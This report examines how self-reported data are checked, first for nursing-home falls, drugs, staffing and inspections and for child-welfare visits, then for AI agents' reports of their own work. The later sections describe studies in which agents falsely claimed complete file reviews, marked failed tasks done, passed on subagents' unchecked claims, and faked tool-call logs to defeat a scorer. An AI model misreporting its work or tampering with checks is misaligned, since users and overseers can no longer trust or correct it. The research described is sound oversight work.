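A false report either includes something that did not happen, such as an invented visit, or leaves out something that did, such as a broken hip. An auditor can check for invented visits by asking families whether a random sample of recorded visits took place. If 2 visits in a sample of 100 were invented, her best estimate is that 2 percent of all recorded visits are false, and the true share probably lies between 0.2 and 7 percent. But checking recorded falls doesn't uncover unrecorded ones. She can find those only by using a list that someone else made.

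A nursing home fills in an MDS form for every resident, so an unreported fall is also a false "no" on that resident's form. An auditor can therefore pick residents instead of reported falls and look for evidence that the "no" is wrong. But if her only evidence is the home's own notes, she will find only the falls that the home recorded in its notes and left off the form.

### Matching reports to bills

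Bills from pharmacies and hospitals are the best outside check on what homes report about drugs and serious injuries. CMS began using bills to correct a self-reported measure on January 28, 2026, starting with antipsychotic drugs. It now counts a long-stay resident whose prescription appears in Medicare or Medicaid claims, or in similar records from private Medicare plans, even if the home did not report the drug. It excludes a resident with schizophrenia only if those records support the diagnosis. CMS calculated that these changes would raise the national rate of antipsychotic use among long-stay residents from 14.64 to 16.98 percent.

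CMS did not say how much of the increase came from unreported drugs and how much from unsupported diagnoses. Chen and Grabowski's figures for 2018 and 2019 implied a rise of about a quarter from the diagnoses alone. Homes may have added fewer false diagnoses since then, or CMS may accept some that the researchers would have rejected.

The higher national rate does not by itself lower homes' scores. CMS set the scoring to divide homes into ten equal groups, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*. A home therefore lost points only if its rate rose more than other homes' rates did, as it would if many of its diagnoses had no support. Homes that had reported honestly should have moved up.

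In January, CMS mistakenly failed to exclude some residents who had a history of schizophrenia and counted their drugs against the homes. It corrected the error and reset the scoring in April, and it found no significant effect on ratings, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*.

A home could still get around the new check by having a doctor put the diagnosis on a bill. That is riskier than a false entry on an assessment, because a false bill to Medicare can lead to a fraud case.

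CMS plans a similar change for falls. The new measure takes effect on January 1, 2027, and should appear on Care Compare that October, according to Skilled Nursing News' *'Little Opportunity to Prepare'* (2026). An industry adviser quoted there expects a version for short stays in January 2028. Families should therefore see a corrected figure about seven years after Sanghavi and colleagues published their national check of fall reports in 2020.

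Jessie McGill of AAPACN, the association for assessment nurses, told Skilled Nursing News that homes have very little control over how hospitals code injuries, so their rates could get worse without any more falls. The objection is fair, because a home will take the blame if a hospital codes a fall when the bone broke from disease. But hospitals have no obvious reason to make this mistake more often for some homes than for others, so it should distort comparisons less than missing reports do. Homes near a hospital with careless coders are an exception.

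McGill also objected that homes have little chance to prepare, because the first calculations may use bills from as far back as January 2026. But using past bills helps in checking honesty, since no home can change what a hospital has already billed.

Nursing homes may gain more influence over the hospital bills. McGill advises them to tell the hospital clearly when an injury did not come from a fall. That is sensible advice for honest homes, but a dishonest one could tell the hospital that a fall was something else. If the patient has dementia, the doctors may have only the home's account of what happened.

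Matching reports to bills costs little once CMS has set it up, but the results arrive months later. It misses falls that staff treated in the nursing home, as well as the many other problems that never produce a bill, such as a resident's declining ability to walk or dress.

After its report on falls, the Inspector General's office recommended that CMS make sure the homes' own fall data are complete and accurate, and that it explore whether similar methods could improve other measures. CMS agreed with both recommendations, but in September 2026 the office still listed them as open and unimplemented, with an update due on January 29, 2027. The new fall measure will only partly meet the first recommendation. It will make the published rate more accurate, but homes could still leave falls out of their assessments.

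### Auditing the home's own records

CMS also began auditing assessments in January 2026, under a law that requires it to check the data behind some of its payments. CMS's *Overview of the Data Validation Process for the SNF Assessment-Based Measures* describes the steps.

1. CMS picks up to 1,500 homes a year at random.
2. It picks up to ten assessments that each home has already submitted.
3. It tells the home which residents' medical records to send, and which sections of them. The home has 45 days.
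4. Reviewers compare the assessments with the records.
5. The home receives a report of the results.

A home that does not send the records can lose 2 percentage points of its annual Medicare payment increase, according to CMS, so a home due a 3 percent increase would get 1 percent. But CMS's *Skilled Nursing Facility Data Validation Process* (2026) states that homes "are not penalized for their validation results", so a home loses nothing if its records contradict its assessments.

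Because the audits carry no penalty (F = 0 in the detection model), they will do little to deter lying. But homes also have less reason to tidy up their records before sending them, so CMS should get a more accurate estimate of how many errors there are.

These audits can find an omitted fall, but they rarely will. Suppose a home submits 400 assessments a year and two of them leave out a serious fall. If CMS picks ten of the 400 at random, the chance that it picks at least one of those two is

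1 − (390 × 389) ÷ (400 × 399) = 4.9%

CMS audits only about one home in ten each year, so the yearly chance of review drops to about 0.5 percent. Even then, reviewers will notice the omission only if the fall appears in the sections of the record that CMS requested.

The audits are more useful for national estimates. If the same share of assessments everywhere left out a serious fall, a sample of 15,000 would include about 75 such assessments. Reviewers could count the falls recorded in the homes' notes, but they couldn't tell how many others there were.

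CMS could find far more omissions by starting from hospital bills. HHS OIG found 18,369 unreported falls in one year, and CMS's audits can cover up to 15,000 assessments a year. If CMS requested the records of residents who had a hospital bill for a fall but no fall on the assessment, the same number of audits could examine about four in five of these cases. The records would also help explain the omissions. A nurse's note about the fall would suggest that the home knew about it and failed to transfer it to the assessment, while a record with no mention of the fall would raise different questions.

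Starting from the home's reports works much better for false diagnoses, because each diagnosis is an entry that an auditor can select and question. CMS has audited schizophrenia diagnoses since January 2023 and lowers the star ratings of homes that it finds have coded them wrongly, a penalty that the new audits lack. The schizophrenia audits can still miss a diagnosis that a doctor signed without examining the resident.

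Sending inspectors costs more than asking for documents, but inspectors can compare the form with the resident as well as with her file. They can find a pressure ulcer on the heel of a woman whose form lists none. CMS tried these checks in five states in 2014 and then announced that it would extend them to every state, according to its *MDS / Staffing Focused Surveys Update* (2015).

### Payroll records

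The HHS Inspector General's office checked whether payroll and other records supported the registered nurses' hours that homes had reported for March 2024. It found problems with 45 of 100 sampled items, according to its report, *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026). The auditors estimated that homes had reported about 938,000 unsupported hours that month, according to *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from the Long Term Care Community Coalition, which campaigns for nursing-home residents.

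The second figure is less alarming than the first. If homes still had about as many residents and nurses as Mukamel and colleagues found, registered nurses worked about 17.7 million hours that month, and the unsupported hours were around 5 percent of that total. Many of the sampled items must therefore have contained fairly small errors.

Some of the errors also made homes look worse. LeadingAge lists hours that nurses worked but the home left out, along with hours that nobody worked and errors involving meal breaks, training and work away from the home. Even an error in the home's favor may be unintentional, such as when a manager forgets to subtract meal breaks.

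A home that fails one of CMS's own payroll audits loses staffing stars, but the Inspector General's results suggest that CMS was not finding many of the errors. Even an accurate payroll record can mislead, because it shows that the home paid a nurse but not what she did during her shift.

### Inspections and complaints

Inspectors can find both omissions and false entries. They can ask a resident about a bruise that nobody recorded, or check whether a nurse listed on the schedule is at work. Inspections are the most expensive check. CMS notes that the federal inspection budget has stayed flat since 2015, while complaint investigations have risen by more than 20 percent.

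Inspectors see a home for a few days, and it may have extra staff on duty while they are there. CMS has pressed states to start more inspections in the evening, at night and on weekends, which should make it harder for homes to appear better than they usually are.

Inspectors also disagree about what counts as serious. From 2022 to 2024, they rated 94 percent of violations as causing no actual harm, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Home Fines Fall Across 49 States Despite More Deficiencies, Report Finds* (2026), which describes an analysis by the Long Term Care Community Coalition. Tennessee's inspectors rated 11.3 percent of infection-control violations as harmful or immediately dangerous. Inspectors in Alabama, Alaska, Maryland, Nevada and Washington, DC, rated none of theirs that way in three years. Homes in those places likely had some harmful lapses, so much of the difference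 probably comes from the inspectors.

Complaints can reveal a false report at any time of year, and the people who make them know things that no document contains. Complaints cost little to receive but a lot to investigate.

LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) reports that CMS announced it would remove the number of complaint allegations and the number of incidents reported by homes from Care Compare on February 25, 2026. CMS blamed data problems caused by a new computer system and changes in how it defines complaints. Removing wrong numbers is reasonable, but families who want to know whether others have complained about a home must now look elsewhere.

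### Location stamps and phone calls

Hospital bills cannot show whether a caseworker visited a child, so child-welfare agencies need other checks. They can have caseworkers log each visit on a phone that records the time and place. If a caseworker logs a made-up visit from her desk, the recorded location will be wrong.

Recording a phone's location costs little, but it only proves that the phone was near the house. A caseworker could log the visit from her car, or record a conversation when nobody answered the door. A photograph of the child, which Indiana already required in the Allen County case, is harder to fake. Location records also intrude on staff privacy, and they can make an honest caseworker look dishonest if she writes up her visits at the end of the day.

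Calling parents and foster carers about a random sample of recorded visits is a more direct test of whether the visits took place. If a caseworker invented one in ten of her visits, ten calls would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one invented visit. If she invented half, five calls would have a 97 percent chance.

Calls also become a stronger deterrent as the lies add up. Suppose an agency calls after 5 percent of visits and gets a clear answer four times out of five. A caseworker who invents one visit has a 4 percent chance of discovery, but one who invents 50 has a chance of

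1 − 0.96⁵⁰ = 87%

An agency with 1,000 foster children makes about 12,000 visits a year, so this plan would take 600 calls. At 15 minutes each, that is 150 hours, or about a month's work for one person.

The answers would need careful interpretation. To discredit the caseworker, a parent under investigation might claim that nobody came, and a foster carer who depends on the agency might protect the caseworker by confirming a visit that never happened. The agency should therefore investigate a disputed visit before deciding whether to dismiss the caseworker. Someone outside the caseworker's team should make the calls, since a supervisor under pressure to close cases has reasons not to find a problem.

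Calls can also find omissions if the agency chooses whom to call from a list of children instead of a list of visits. CMS could do the same for falls by calling a random sample of residents' families and asking whether their relative had fallen and gone to the hospital. But calls will miss any child the agency never listed, such as one it left off after dismissing a neighbor's report.

| Check | Can it find inventions? | Can it find omissions? | Main weakness | Cost |
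| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching to bills | Yes, if the real event would produce a bill | Yes, if the event produced a bill | Injuries that nobody sent to a hospital | Low, but slow |
| Payroll records | Yes | Yes, for paid hours | Do not show what staff did | Moderate |
| Audits of the home's records | Yes, unless the records are false too | Only if the home wrote the event down elsewhere | Depend on the home's own notes | Moderate |
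| Unannounced inspections | Sometimes | Sometimes | Cover only a few days | High |
| Complaints | If someone sees the false report | If someone knows about the event | Silence proves nothing | Low to receive, high to investigate |
| Location stamps | Yes, if the caseworker never went | No | Do not show that she saw the child | Low |
| Calls to families | Yes | Yes, if the caller starts from a list of people | People may be afraid, mistaken or dishonest | Low |

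### What to do when scores keep rising

When self-reported scores rise year after year, CMS cannot easily tell how much of the rise is real. It can give those scores less weight in the overall rating, which reduces what a home can gain by inflating them.

A simple model shows why the best weight is lower than it looks. Suppose that a home's reported score, measured from the national average, is

reported score = true quality + w × g

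where w is the weight CMS gives the score and g is how readily the home inflates it. CMS then estimates the home's quality as w times the reported score. If quality and g vary by the same amount between homes and are unrelated, the average squared error in the rating is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term comes from ignoring some real information, and the second from the inflation that the weight itself encourages.

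| Weight on the reported score | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

At full weight, the rating is no more accurate than if CMS had ignored the scores. A weight of 0.59 is better than 0.68, because homes inflate their scores less when less depends on them, even though a statistician who studied the scores that homes report at 0.68 would conclude that 0.68 was exactly right. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have made this argument formally.

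The gain in this example is modest, and it applies only to misreporting that the rating causes. A lower weight would not prevent a nurse from forgetting to enter a fall.

CMS's other response is to raise the number of points a home needs for each star, as it did in July 2026. This keeps the ratings useful for comparing homes when most have four or five stars. CMS raises the thresholds by only half the average improvement, so homes that improve keep some of the benefit. Its policy calls for small updates every six months, whereas earlier updates were irregular and often larger, according to LeadingAge.

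An honest home can still lose a star. Suppose a home needs 1,600 points for five stars on quality measures, and an honest home has 1,610. Over the next year, half of all homes learn to fill in their forms more favorably and gain 80 points each, while care stays the same everywhere. The average improvement is 40 points, so CMS raises the threshold by half that, to 1,620. The honest home drops to four stars, while a home that inflated its score from 1,560 to 1,640 rises to five.

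Losing the fifth star for quality measures can also cost the honest home a star overall, as Plante Moran pointed out. Its manager now has more reason to copy the others. If all honest homes do the same, scores will rise again and so will the threshold.

Raising thresholds cannot correct for false reports because it does not change how homes rank. The new antipsychotic measure does change the ranking, because it raises the rates of homes that underreported their antipsychotic use. CMS would help honest homes more by checking a few more measures against outside records than by raising the thresholds on all of them.

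### Fewer checks on the best-rated homes

On September 8, 2026, CMS began risk-based surveys, which are shorter inspections for homes it considers lower-risk. About 12 percent of homes were to qualify at first, and each qualifying home gets a gold trophy on its Care Compare page. CMS (2026) argues that states with flat budgets should spend less time at good homes and more at homes where residents are in greater danger. It also hopes homes will hire more staff to qualify.

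CMS had tested shorter, risk-based inspections since 2023 at more than 100 homes in 22 states. According to a law firm's summary, Hall Render's *CMS Implements Nationwide Risk-Based Surveys For Higher-Performing Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2026), CMS reported that inspectors found about as many problems as in a full inspection and spent roughly half the time on site. A trial of that size can easily miss a difference in serious findings. If full inspections would have found harm at ten of 100 homes and short ones found it at six, the gap could be due to chance.

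Halving the time spent at 12 percent of homes frees only about 6 percent of the time that inspectors spend on routine inspections, assuming the homes are of average size. Also sending half as many inspectors to those homes would bring the saving in working hours to about 9 percent.

Hall Render lists eleven conditions a home must meet. The table groups the last three and adds the source of the information for each.

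| Condition | Source of the information |
| --- | --- |
| Five stars overall | Inspections, payroll, the home's assessments and claims |
| At least three stars for staffing | Payroll and the home's assessments |
| No recent violation involving actual harm, immediate danger or substandard care | Inspectors |
| Inspection score in the better half of the state | Inspectors |
| A standard inspection in the past 18 months | State records |
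| No failed payroll audit | CMS's auditors |
| No failed MDS audit | CMS's auditors |
| Fewer than two residents aged 65 or over who gained a schizophrenia diagnosis after admission | The home's assessments |
| No staffing waiver, no new owner since the last inspection, and not a candidate for CMS's program for the worst homes | Government records |

The inspection condition matters most because it excludes every home in the worse half of its state, however good the home's own figures look. The schizophrenia condition is also well chosen because it targets a trick that CMS knows homes have used.

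Self-reported figures still help decide which of the remaining homes qualify for five stars overall. Homes in the best tenth of their state have five inspection stars and need no help from their other ratings. Homes in roughly the next quarter have four, so they need five stars for either staffing or quality measures. The rest of the better half have three and need five stars for both. A home with four inspection stars and three staffing stars could therefore qualify because of its quality measures, most of which rely on the home's own assessments. But HHS OIG found that five-star homes are no better than others at reporting serious falls.

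The condition about failed MDS audits may not help with this. A CMS official indicated in March that homes that had failed a schizophrenia audit would probably not qualify, according to a news digest from ACHCA (2026), an association of nursing-home administrators. If that is all the condition covers, a home could leave out every fall and still meet it. The new audits of assessments have no pass mark, so a home cannot fail them.

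The inspection conditions also have a weakness, since a home can meet the one about harmful violations either because its care is good or because its state's inspectors rarely classify anything as harm. In *CMS's New Risk-Based Survey Policy for Nursing Homes* (2026), LTCCC objects to the program and argues that missed violations inflate the scores CMS uses to pick homes. Shorter inspections could add to this, because if inspectors miss a problem for lack of time, the home keeps its good score and may qualify for another short inspection.

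The smaller sample makes inspectors likely to miss some problems. Inspectors begin with six residents, and at homes with up to 174 residents CMS requires two inspectors instead of four, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawmakers Sound Alarm on CMS’ New Risk-Based Survey* (2026). If ten of a home's 100 residents are getting poor care, a random sample of six has a 48 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 74 percent for a sample of twelve. Inspectors can add residents only after they see a problem.

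In October, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mazie Hirono wrote to CMS about the program and asked for answers by November 9. They cited figures from the National Consumer Voice for Quality Long-Term Care, an advocacy group, showing that about half of the newly eligible homes would not have qualified a year earlier. This suggests that whether a home qualifies can change quickly, which is awkward because a home normally stays eligible for six months. The group also reported that 478 of the newly eligible homes had gone more than a year without a standard inspection, but that is less worrying than it sounds because the average gap between inspections is about 13 months.

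The senators also noted that 27 eligible homes had received CMS's abuse warning since September 2025. A home cannot have five stars while that warning limits its inspection rating, so these homes probably either lost the warning before they qualified or received it afterwards.

Consumer Voice published a further analysis in November. Kauffman (2026), in *Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal ‘gold trophy’ status*, reported on the Iowa homes it identified. According to Kauffman, inspectors had cited 173 of the 1,699 qualifying homes nationwide for abuse-related violations between April 2025 and July 2026. They cited 42 homes for abuse or neglect itself, 53 for failing to investigate it properly, and 100 for failing to report it, with some homes cited for more than one type of violation.

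These figures don't show that gold-trophy homes are worse than others, because the analysis gives no rate for other homes. Most of the violations also fell short of abuse. But one in 17 gold-trophy homes had recently left out something the law required them to report. Failing to report an allegation matters here because CMS is now relying more on what these homes tell it.

CMS still lets states choose a full inspection at any qualifying home, and requires one if a complaint investigation has confirmed abuse of any severity since the home joined the list. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem. If no one does, and the home has left the problem out of its reports, the state may have no reason to send more inspectors.

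In the detection model, the program raises G, because five stars now bring a trophy and a shorter inspection, and it may also lower the chance of discovery at the same homes. CMS could offset this cheaply by using hospital bills to find and remove any home that had failed to report several serious falls, and by giving full inspections to a random one in ten qualifying homes, or about 170 per cycle. Comparing the results of the full and short inspections would also show whether the short ones miss serious problems, which a trial at about 100 homes could not show.

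## How accurate are AI agents' reports of their own work?

AI agents report their own work almost perfectly on some tasks and very poorly on others. In a test on mathematical proofs, they claimed success in fewer than one in a hundred failed runs. In a test on reviewing files, they gave misleading reports in about four in five of the runs where they skipped files. Four models took both tests and reported far more accurately on the proofs, so differences between the models tested can't fully explain the gap.

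### The report, the log and the result

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file reader or a web browser, and take many steps without a person directing each one. When it stops, it gives the user a report on what it did and found. Many users read little else, because they use an agent to avoid doing the work or watching it being done.

A user who doubts an agent's report can check the log, where the software around the model records every tool call and its result, to see whether the agent did the work. She can also check the output, such as a finished proof or an edited spreadsheet, to see whether the work succeeded.

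Suppose an agent reports that it read all 200 files of a program and found no security flaws. If the log shows that it opened only 120, the agent has overclaimed, even if the program is secure. If it opened all 200 but missed a flaw, its conclusion is wrong but its account of its work is true.

### Reviewing hundreds of files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports of their own work with logs. They gave twelve models a set of five file-review tasks called OverclaimBench. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the setup of a company's servers (100 files), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files) and plan a software team's next round of work (519 documents). Each of the eight proprietary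 models could take in all the files for any one task at once, so those models did not skip files for lack of room.

Each agent had instructions to explain how it had scoped its review, with no pressure to hide anything. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

A program then searched the logs for the files each agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file, so a word search that returned one such line counted as opening the whole file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent.

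| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The bottom two rows make up the 80.4 percent of incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues call misleading, or 55 percent of all runs. Agents disclosed about a fifth of their incomplete reviews, while nursing homes reported nearly three-fifths of their serious falls, though the two figures measure very different things.

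Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read all 221 files of the payments service and added that this was "not a sample". It had skipped 46 of them, including the file with the defect it missed.

An agent's report can be true and still mislead by leaving something out. GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of the payments service's 221 files and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but an agent can compile a file without seeing its contents. A user would probably assume that the agent had read them all.

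The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of the twelve models, but it did not mention the gap in another 66 percent. All of Opus 5's misleading reports were false claims, which it made in 59 percent of its incomplete runs. When false claims and omissions are both counted, Opus 5 misled least often, Grok-4.6 misled in 76 percent of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6-luna misled most often, at 96 percent.

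Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim if the log contradicts it. They do not infer intent, so an overclaim need not be deliberate falsification.

### What the users would have missed

The researchers planted between one and four serious defects in each task, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4 percent missed by agents that opened every file. Agents that did not mention the gap in their review missed 42.0 percent.

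Agents that disclosed the gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8 percent. Part of the reason is probably that disclosure was more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. The 1.8 figure also pools different tasks and models, so it does not isolate the effect of skipping files.

Agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2 percent of the defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8 percent when some or all of it was missing. Falsely claiming to have read everything does further harm, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to look again. When Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs and named the main group it had left out, the user knew where to start checking.

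Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, some runs restated the flawed step in its correct form and then approved the proof. Their reports included claims that the agent had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one that had none. The log cannot show that such a claim is false, because it records what text the model received but not whether the model checked it.

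### Handing work to other agents

Some agents can split a job among subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps, using six models and 1,200 additional runs. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

Subagents made the reviews more thorough. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and agents found 69.6 percent of the defects instead of 49.9 percent. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. That conclusion is fair for the incomplete reviews, but users care about all the reports they get, and misleading reports fell from 46 to about 31 percent of all runs.

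An agent that relies on subagents may also pass on their errors, just as a supervisor who signs off on a visit that a caseworker invented approves a false record. In both cases, the remedy is for someone to check the underlying work.

### How far to trust the figures

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete reviews into the three groups, using each agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had and had not opened. The researchers had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and all eight judgments matched in 91.1 percent of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or had just not mentioned the gap, so the total of 80.4 percent is more reliable than its division into 52.8 and 27.5 percent. But repeating the judgments tests only their consistency, and a human reader might classify some reports differently. Claude Opus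 4.8 also comes from the developer of three of the models it assessed.

The choice of tasks limits the results more. Smyth and colleagues developed the five tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made them large and tedious partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore describe long, demanding reviews and should not be applied to agents' work in general.

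### Proving theorems

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported very different results from a test of nine models on 341 problems from advanced mathematics. The agents had to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. They could spend up to $200 on each problem and had to finish by reporting it as solved or unsolved. A separate program then copied the agent's proof into a fresh version of the problem and checked it.

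The agents' reports agreed with the checker in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, or 99.7 percent. All ten errors were false claims of success. Another 100 runs, 98 of them by Claude Fable 5, had no recorded report.

The 99.7 percent figure makes the agents look slightly better than they should, because 1,700 of the 3,069 runs succeeded and reporting a success doesn't test an agent's honesty. The 1,369 failed proofs are a better test, and agents reported ten of them (0.7 percent) as solved. If all 100 runs without a report were failures, the share among failures with a report is still only 0.8 percent.

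Four models took both tests.

| Model | Incomplete file reviews with a misleading report | Failed proofs reported as solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 of 61 (59%) | 0 of 130 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40 of 53 (75%) | 0 of 160 (98 runs had no report) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62 of 75 (83%) | 1 of 189 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 of 59 (95%) | 1 of 140 |

The agents reported failure accurately even though a false claim would have been the easiest way to stop working. A report of "solved" ended the run. If an agent reported "unsolved" before using a tenth of its budget, the software normally rejected the report and told the agent that it had not worked hard enough. This happened in 835 runs. The agents went on to solve the problem in 118 of those runs, and at most ten of the other 717 ended in a false claim of success.

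### Visible success, expected checks or a different task?

The agents working on proofs had a Lean tool that tested whether their proof compiled, so they usually knew whether it worked before they reported. The agents reviewing files could also check their work, since their tool results showed which files they had opened. The difference may be that the Lean tool shows directly whether a proof compiled, while an agent reviewing files has to go back and count the files it opened.

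Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, examined how visible success affects judgments of an agent's work. Their agent edited a website's sign-up page over six rounds to increase sign-ups. A simulation of the site's users, on a network the agent could not reach, determined the number of sign-ups. In all 54 rounds of the experiment, the agent claimed that its change would help, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56 percent of them.

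A stronger model then judged the changes without seeing the sign-up numbers. On average, 44 percent of the changes it accepted had reduced sign-ups. The judge made no errors in a second task, where the page had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by looking at it, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text.

Making success visible helped a separate judge who looked for it, but did not make the agent's own claims reliable. Half of the changes the agent presented as progress on the second task achieved nothing, mostly because it kept polishing a page that already met every requirement.

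This is thin evidence about final reports. On the first task, the agent was predicting what its change would do, so its errors were overconfidence rather than overclaims about finished work. On the second, the experiment counted any edit with a stated reason as a claim of progress, rather than asking the agent whether the page met the requirements. Park and Choi describe the work as a pilot, with one agent model and three repetitions of each setup. The judge was right in all 18 rounds, but a judge with a 15 percent error rate would do that about one time in twenty.

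The agents writing proofs had reason to expect that someone would check their answers, because their instructions told them not to bypass proof checking and their folder contained the list of results to grade. The agents reviewing files had no such warning. Expecting a check may have kept the first group accurate, much as the risk of an audit is meant to keep a nursing home's reports accurate.

But an agent that expects a check may try to defeat it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Smyth and colleagues, an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that agents expecting the scorer to inspect their logs had tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. AutoformBench gave agents much less opportunity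 to tamper, because its checker took only the proof files and ignored everything else the agent had changed.

The proof agents had to choose between "solved" and "unsolved", but the file reviewers wrote free text and could describe what they had covered without mentioning the rest. Forcing reviewers to make a similar choice would stop them from staying silent about unfinished work, as they did in 27.5 percent of incomplete reviews, but some might then make a false claim instead. It would not by itself prevent the false claims found in another 52.8 percent.

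The proofs were also difficult in a different way. Their instructions warned that the problems were hard, and an agent that fails to prove a difficult theorem has an obvious excuse, unlike one that stops early on a feasible task and skips half the files.

Neither benchmark varied these conditions one at a time. Researchers could do so by giving some file-review agents a tool that lists the files they have not opened, and telling some that a person will compare their report with the log. To detect a fall in misleading reports from 80 to 60 percent, each group would need about 80 incomplete reviews, or about 120 runs at the current rate of skipping. If the tool led more agents to finish the work, fewer reviews would be incomplete and the test would need more runs.

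### Did the stronger agent become less honest?

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, compared two agents on 361 desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The stronger agent used the model qwen3.7-plus in three roles, one to check whether the task was possible, one to make a plan, and one to carry it out with a mouse and keyboard. It fully solved 290 tasks. It claimed success on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed, and acknowledged an obstacle in only three of those claims.

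The third role had a command for declaring failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls to the model. In one run, the agent wrote in its reasoning, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then marked the task as done.

The weaker agent, a small open model called UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 tasks. Kumar and colleagues count 142 runs in which it declared failure and none in which the stronger agent did. They conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble.

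The weaker agent's 142 declared failures were probably runs cut off by the 100-step limit rather than runs in which the agent chose to report a problem. It claimed success in 214 of its 361 runs, which leaves 147, and exactly 147 of its runs reached the limit.

If so, the two agents behaved alike. The stronger agent failed 71 times. It ran out of steps in six of these failures, a content filter stopped it in one, and it claimed success in the other 64. The weaker agent also claimed success when it stopped by itself, and 118 of its 214 claims were false. It made fewer false claims per failure because it more often ran out of steps before making a claim.

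The stronger agent also reported some problems before it began work. In its first role, it correctly refused 20 tasks as impossible. It accepted another seven impossible tasks and later falsely claimed success on all of them.

These false claims may include honest mistakes as well as overclaims, because Kumar and colleagues checked them against the final state of the computer and not against the agents' logs. Some failed tasks had earned partial credit, and one scored zero because the benchmark's checking program crashed. The two agents differed in design as well as capability, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of capability. In OverclaimBench, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones from the same family to mislead when their reviews were incomplete.

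The length of a run was more informative. The stronger agent's claims of success were right 88 percent of the time when it finished within ten steps, but only 41 percent of the time when it took more than 50. Its claims were therefore least reliable on long tasks, which users would find hardest to check.

### What developers report, and what newer models do

AI developers now look for this behavior themselves. Smyth and colleagues cite several system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 include scores for false claims that a task is complete. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the model's misaligned behaviors in coding work.

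OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that claims to have reviewed everything may score higher than one that discloses a gap. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete file reviews were still misleading. This doesn't show that the training failed, because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it. But training a model to report that a task is impossible may not teach it to report that it stopped halfway through a task it could have finished.

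A study of 20,574 real coding sessions, which Smyth and colleagues also cite, found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6 percent of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted. Because this is a share of those episodes and not of all sessions, users can't infer from it how often to expect an inaccurate report.

The best evidence on models released since September 2026 is Arnal and colleagues' test, which included GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Astra reported two of its 60 failed proofs as solved, and DeepSeek reported one of its 161 as solved. Astra's rate of 3.3 percent was the highest of the nine models, but two cases are too few to show that its reports are less accurate than the others'.

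These results are little evidence of how either model would report on a long file review. OverclaimBench did not include Astra, and it tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Flash. That model gave misleading reports on 57 of its 67 incomplete reviews.

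## How should an AI agent be judged when the person it serves cannot check its report?

Anyone who hires an AI agent for people who cannot check its work should judge it against records that neither the agent nor its seller can change. For many tasks in care, telephone and hospital records would do. Companies that sell customer-service agents often treat a customer's silence as a sign of success instead. That may work well enough for people who complain when something goes wrong, but silence reveals almost nothing about how well an agent has served people with dementia.

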